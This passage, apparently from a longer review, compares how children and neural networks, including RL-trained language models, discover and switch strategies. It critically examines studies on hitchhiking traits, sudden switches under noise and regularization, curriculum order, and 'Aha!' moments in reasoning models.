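The covariance is positive if attempts with the trait tend to earn more reward. Suppose a model uses a new strategy on 20% of its attempts and its old strategy on the rest, and the new strategy succeeds 90% of the time and the old one 60%. The average reward is 0.66 and the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.048. If training reproduced each attempt in proportion to its reward, use of the new strategy would rise by 0.048 / 0.66, or about 7 percentage points, to 27%.

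Now suppose the model restates the problem first in 60% of attempts that use the new strategy and 30% of other attempts, and that restating doesn't affect success. Restating would still rise from 36% to 38% of all attempts, because training makes the better strategy more common and restating occurs more often with it. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. In language models trained with GRPO, their estimates closely matched the changes they measured in sampled attempts.

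A researcher who compared checkpoints from such a run would see restating increase steadily along with the new strategy and might conclude that restating was preparing the model to use it. To check, the researcher could repeat the training with several seeds while preventing the model from restating problems. If the new strategy spread just as quickly, the model did not need to restate problems to learn the strategy.

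## How far children's records can guide the reading of a training run

A researcher can code a network's checkpoints much as they would a child's trials, but a pattern that appears in both may not have the same cause. The best evidence on this question comes from studies that gave people and networks similar tasks.

### Finding a simpler strategy nobody mentioned

Schuck, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Spontaneous discovery of novel task solutions in children*, tested children aged 8 to 10 and young adults. Participants saw a patch of colored squares inside a frame and pressed one of two keys, depending on which corner of the frame was nearest the patch. From the second block of 180 trials onward, the color of the patch also indicated the correct key, but nobody told them. They could go on judging position without getting stuck, much as a child can go on using count-all. On some trials the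 patch was exactly in the center, so only its color could guide the choice, and the researchers could use these trials to distinguish the two strategies.

By the seventh and eighth blocks, 7 of 22 children and 7 of 21 adults were using color. In a second experiment with longer displays, 8 of 25 children and 4 of 16 adults did. (Schuck and colleagues give the combined figure for children as 13 of 47, but the counts from the two experiments add up to 15.) The children seem to have been about as good as the adults at finding a better strategy, even though they were much worse at carrying out the one they had been taught, making about three times as many errors on ordinary trials. But with so few participants, the true difference in discovery rates could be around 20 percentage points in either direction.

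Afterward, 43% of the children said they had noticed the color pattern, so some may have noticed it without switching. But the question could have suggested the answer. The researchers describe the switches as abrupt, but they measured color use in half-blocks of 90 trials, about half the number of sums a child solved in Siegler and Jenkins's study.

*Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks* (Löwe, Touzo and colleagues, 2024) compared 99 adults with 99 tiny networks on a related task. Dots drifted across a screen, and their direction determined which key was correct. After 400 trials, the adults could also use the dots' color. They had been right only about 60% of the time on the trials with the noisiest motion, so any large improvement there had to come from color.

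The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's accuracy on those trials. To avoid mistaking chance variation for a jump, they counted a switch as sudden only if the curve was steeper than any from a control group for whom color never became useful. By this standard, 49 of the 99 people switched suddenly, and 39 of those 49 reported using color. Among the networks, 46 of 99 switched suddenly. They did so after an average of 175 trials with useful color, compared with 130 for people.

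### What noise and regularization did

Each network had one input for motion and one for color, and multiplied each input by two adjustable numbers, a weight and a gate. If either number was close to zero, that input hardly affected the answer. Regularization is a penalty that discourages large values during training. Here it applied to the gates and pulled them toward zero. Leaving noise aside, a positive color gate grew on a given trial only if

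color input × color weight × error > penalty.

The color input averaged 0.22 and the penalty was 0.07. Just before color became useful, the color weight averaged 1.2 in the networks that later switched suddenly and 0.4 in the others. If the error on a trial is 0.5, the product of input, weight and error is 0.132 for the first group, which exceeds the penalty and opens the gate, and 0.044 for the second, which is too small. Once the gate opens slightly, the weight also grows faster and opens the gate further, so a series of small updates can produce a sharp change in behavior.

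The difference in weights came from random noise that the researchers added to every update. No network switched suddenly without this noise, and all of them did with enough of it. The amount needed is uncertain, because every network switched at about the noise level that produced only 46 switches in the main simulation. Löwe and colleagues call the larger weights "silent knowledge", but the weights are better described as a lucky head start, because color had been random until then and there was nothing to know about it. When the researchers gave new networks this head start, the proportion that switched suddenly rose to 70.7%.

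A stronger penalty made sudden switches rarer and later. Networks with no penalty, or with a milder kind, generally improved sooner, and their delays did not vary as widely as people's. The researchers also tested networks with a hidden layer of 48 units between the inputs and the outputs. With the original kind of penalty, 18.2% of these networks switched suddenly.

These results show that a learner can switch suddenly, after a long delay, without any special mechanism for insight. They are much weaker evidence that people switch for the same reason. Löwe and colleagues had adjusted each network to match one person's accuracy before color became useful. The model reproduced how many people changed strategy, but the networks that switched were no more likely than chance to be paired with people who switched.

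### The same 240 trials for people and networks

Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues made the closest comparison in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026). They asked 207 adults to sort cartoon bugs into "good" and "bad". The wings, body pattern and antennae each came in two versions, making eight different bugs. One feature gave the right answer for six of them, and the other two were exceptions. Participants heard whether they were right after each of 240 trials, divided into five blocks.

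Some participants saw 25% exceptions in every block. For others, the share rose from 0% to 50% or fell from 50% to 0%. The researchers then trained a separate small network on each person's exact sequence of trials, updating it after every trial. For each block, they tested which strategy best fitted the answers: the simple rule, the rule with its exceptions, another rule based on one feature, always giving the same answer, or guessing.

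People and networks both tended to adopt the simple rule first. When exceptions stayed at 25%, 30 of 63 people were using the rule alone by the third block, and 16 the rule with its exceptions. Early in training, people and networks also got fewer than half of the exceptions right. Guessing would get about half of them right, whereas the simple rule gets them all wrong.

The table gives the results of a final test without feedback.

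| Exceptions during training | People: rule with exceptions | Networks: rule with exceptions | People: rule only | Networks: rule only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradually added | 65% | 51% | 22% | 19% |
| Constant | 44% | 41% | 30% | 40% |
| Gradually withdrawn | 19% | 29% | 57% | 58% |

Rubruck and colleagues measured the match by comparing the proportions of people and networks using each strategy in each block and at the test. The average difference was 0.091, or about 9 percentage points. When they randomly reassigned the networks to the three training orders, the average difference was 0.120, and none of the 5,000 reassignments gave one as low as 0.091. The order of the examples therefore affected networks and people in similar ways.

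The match is still fairly loose. If 0.091 is an average over the five strategies, about 23 in every 100 networks would have to change strategy for the two groups to agree, compared with 30 in 100 after random reassignment. The researchers had also fitted the networks to human accuracy on rules and exceptions. They tried 35 combinations of learning rate and noise, made the networks answer at random on some trials, and kept the settings that came closest to people's accuracy. Networks with accuracy similar to people's on both rules and exceptions will often fall into the same strategy categories as people, so the fitting probably produced part of the match.

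The benefit of adding exceptions gradually is less open to this objection, because it appeared with 34 of the 35 combinations. A second experiment, with 1,027 people, is also more convincing, because the researchers kept the network settings from the first and refitted only the rate of random answers. Before the main task, participants learned a rule about either one feature or two features combined. In the networks, learning a one-feature rule made the internal representations of different bugs vary almost entirely along one dimension, which left more to unlearn, so adding exceptions gradually should have helped more after one-feature practice. Among the participants, it helped both groups, and the one-feature group gained more. By the last block, it raised the share of people using the rule with its exceptions from 42% to 79% after one-feature practice, and from 51% to 73% after two-feature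 practice.

For a microgenetic study, one label per 48 trials is too coarse. A person who mixes two strategies gets a single label, and the analysis treats the remaining answers as lapses. The labels also can't show when a person first used a strategy. A stricter test of the match would also check whether the network paired with a person predicts that person's strategy better than another network trained under the same conditions does.

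The participants were also adults. *Category learning in adults but not children benefits from delayed introduction* (Song, Printzlau and colleagues, 2026) reports that late exceptions helped adults but not children aged 7 to 9 as a group, although the older children showed some advantage. *Delaying exception introduction enhances children's hippocampal engagement during category learning* (Vijayarajah, Mack and Schlichting, 2026) also found that the timing of exceptions did not affect how well children of this age learned them. Rubruck and colleagues suggest that adults may have more to unlearn. That would fit their theory, but it also means that a network resembling adults may be a poor guide to children.

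### What each difference does to the comparison

The children in Siegler and Jenkins's study solved at most 210 problems each. Training a large network can take hundreds of thousands or millions of updates, and each update usually combines many examples. *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments*, a 2025 article, notes that animals often learn a completely new rule in a few trials, which is hard to reconcile with how networks train. The number of trials a child needs to discover a strategy is therefore almost no guide to how many updates a network will need.

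The pace of learning can be measured in time or in rounds, and the choice affects the comparison. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) describes programs that trained for about as long as people practiced, 315 seconds, but completed 5,000 rounds in that time. The programs found a short-sighted strategy first and the best one later. The order in which strategies appear is easier to compare with people's than the pace is, provided that people and networks have the same strategies available.

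That condition often fails. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and propose that the models add by manipulating these helices. A researcher who coded this as count-all or the min strategy would learn nothing about how the models add. Researchers can borrow the practice of coding every problem from studies of children, but they have to develop the coding categories by studying the network.

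Prior skills weaken claims of discovery for both children and language models. A child may already know the min strategy when a study begins, and a strategy may have appeared in a language model's earlier training data. A small network that starts from random weights has learned nothing yet, so the researcher can choose what it learns first, as Rubruck and colleagues did. This makes it much easier to test whether a particular skill helps the network discover a strategy, but the result may not apply to a large language model with many other skills.

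Children can also think about what they are doing. Lauren could explain why counting on from six was allowed, and a child may reject a bad idea without trying it. A network does not choose or review the changes that training makes to its weights, so children's apparent avoidance of illegitimate strategies is a poor reason to expect a network to avoid them. A language model can describe its method, but the description is another output, so a researcher should check it against other evidence, as coders do when a child claims to have counted from one. Long pauses have no counterpart in simple networks, which do the same amount of calculation for every answer.

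Forgetting makes children's records harder to interpret. In an experiment by Knabe, Schonberg and Vlach (2023), four-year-olds learned a name for a new object and then judged whether similar objects had the same name. They accepted fewer of these objects after a five-minute delay than immediately, although they had learned nothing new about the original object during that time. A child who returns to count-all after a week may also have forgotten something. A saved network, by contrast, does not change unless it is trained further. If it returns to an old strategy at the next checkpoint, and the researcher has sampled enough answers to rule out chance, the training updates between the two checkpoints must have caused the change.

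Rubruck and colleagues used this advantage to examine one of their own results. Networks that had seen more and more exceptions became slightly worse at the simple rule, while people did not. When the researchers retrained the networks with an extra block containing the usual 25% exceptions, this decline disappeared. The last examples the networks saw had apparently influenced them too much.

A researcher can also test a frozen checkpoint as often as necessary without teaching it anything. If a child does not use a strategy on 20 sums, the chance of using it on each could still be as high as 14%. That upper limit drops to about 0.03% for a checkpoint that does not use the strategy in 10,000 independent attempts. The evidence that a strategy was absent before a certain point can therefore be much stronger for a network than for a child.

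Because a network can be copied, a researcher can test whether earlier training gradually prepared it to switch strategies, using a method that is impossible with a child. The researcher could take a checkpoint from shortly before a switch, make 100 copies, and continue training each with different examples and noise. If nearly all the copies soon switched, the network was already close to switching. If their switching times varied as widely as those of networks trained from the beginning, the earlier training had probably brought it no closer.

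Researchers can also identify a cause more directly by altering a network. In one version of their second experiment, Rubruck and colleagues kept the hidden layer fixed. Adding exceptions gradually still helped, but equally after both kinds of practice, so the effect of earlier practice depended on changes in the hidden layer. This is strong evidence about the networks, but people could show the same effect for another reason.

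### A change of approach within one answer

Some language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and occasionally write something like "wait" and try another approach. This can resemble a child's moment of discovery, except that a child who hits on the min strategy halfway through a sum may remember it for the next one. The model's weights don't change while it answers, so it is no more likely to use the new approach in a new conversation than it was before. A strategy adopted over training shows up as a difference in how checkpoints solve the same problems.

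d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, combine the two timescales in their definition of an "Aha!" moment. For a given problem and checkpoint, it requires that:

1. all earlier checkpoints usually failed on the problem
2. their answers rarely contained a change of approach
3. at this checkpoint, answers with a change of approach are correct more often than answers overall.

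The researchers trained language models with reinforcement learning on crossword clues, math problems and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a crowded grid. They sampled answers every 50 steps and used another model, GPT-4o, to check more than a million of them for changes of approach. On the math problems, GPT-4o's judgments agreed well with the majority view of human coders (kappa = 0.79).

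Changes of approach appeared in 6.31% of answers overall. For the smallest model, which provided most of the data, 2.57% of answers with a change were correct, compared with 16.44% of those without. But this comparison averages over very different cases, which is the same mistake Siegler found in the timing studies.

| Task | Answers with a change of approach | Correct without a change | Correct with a change |
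| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crossword clues | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Math | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

About 83% of the changes of approach came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved. Even if changing approach had made no difference within any task, only about 5% of the answers containing a change would have been correct. Most of the overall gap therefore comes from the mixture of tasks.

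In math, the model succeeded less often on attempts where it changed approach. The gap was 18 percentage points, but it fell to about 8 when the researchers accounted for which problem the model was solving and how randomly it chose its words. The remaining gap doesn't show that changing approach causes failure, because the model could be changing approach when an attempt is already going badly. On crossword clues, attempts with a change of approach appeared to succeed more often, but after the same adjustment the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

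Only 1.79% of samples met the full definition of an "Aha!" moment, and some of these may have been luck, because the researchers took eight answers per problem at each setting and even a tiny improvement met the third condition. They also give conflicting figures for another model, DeepSeek-R1, which changed approach in at most 0.25% of answers according to one passage and 4.96% according to a table.

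Changes of approach did not become more useful as training went on. But training raised the smallest model's math score only from 31% to 35%, so there may have been few new strategies to detect. These models are also far weaker than the best ones of late 2026. A run with a large jump in performance, like the one in Sun and colleagues' programming puzzles, would be a better place to look for new strategies.

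Asking the model to reconsider worked better than waiting for it to do so on its own. When the model was told to rethink the problem and try again, its math accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Researchers could find out how much the instruction to rethink contributed by comparing this result with a second attempt in which they only ask for the answer again.

A language model can also improve over several attempts in one conversation, because its earlier attempts remain in the text it reads. This resembles a child's practice session more closely than either a single answer or a training run does. Xiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Grounding Before Generalizing*, using puzzles that required finding three ways to open a door with levers. People needed an average of 5 attempts to find the first solution if they had experience with a similar puzzle, and 9 if they did not. None of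 four language models improved significantly on the first solution, but two found the second one faster. The models had only read descriptions of the earlier solutions, though, so they had not practised as the people had.

Switching strategies partway through an answer could still play a part in how a new strategy spreads over training. With practice, SCADS* switches to the shortcut earlier in a problem. Researchers could look for the same pattern in a language model by recording where in each answer it switches to the new strategy. If the switch came steadily earlier from one checkpoint to the next, switching partway through would be an early stage of adopting the strategy. If later checkpoints began with the new strategy more often, but switches partway through stayed as rare and as late as before, those switches would probably be unrelated to the strategy's spread.
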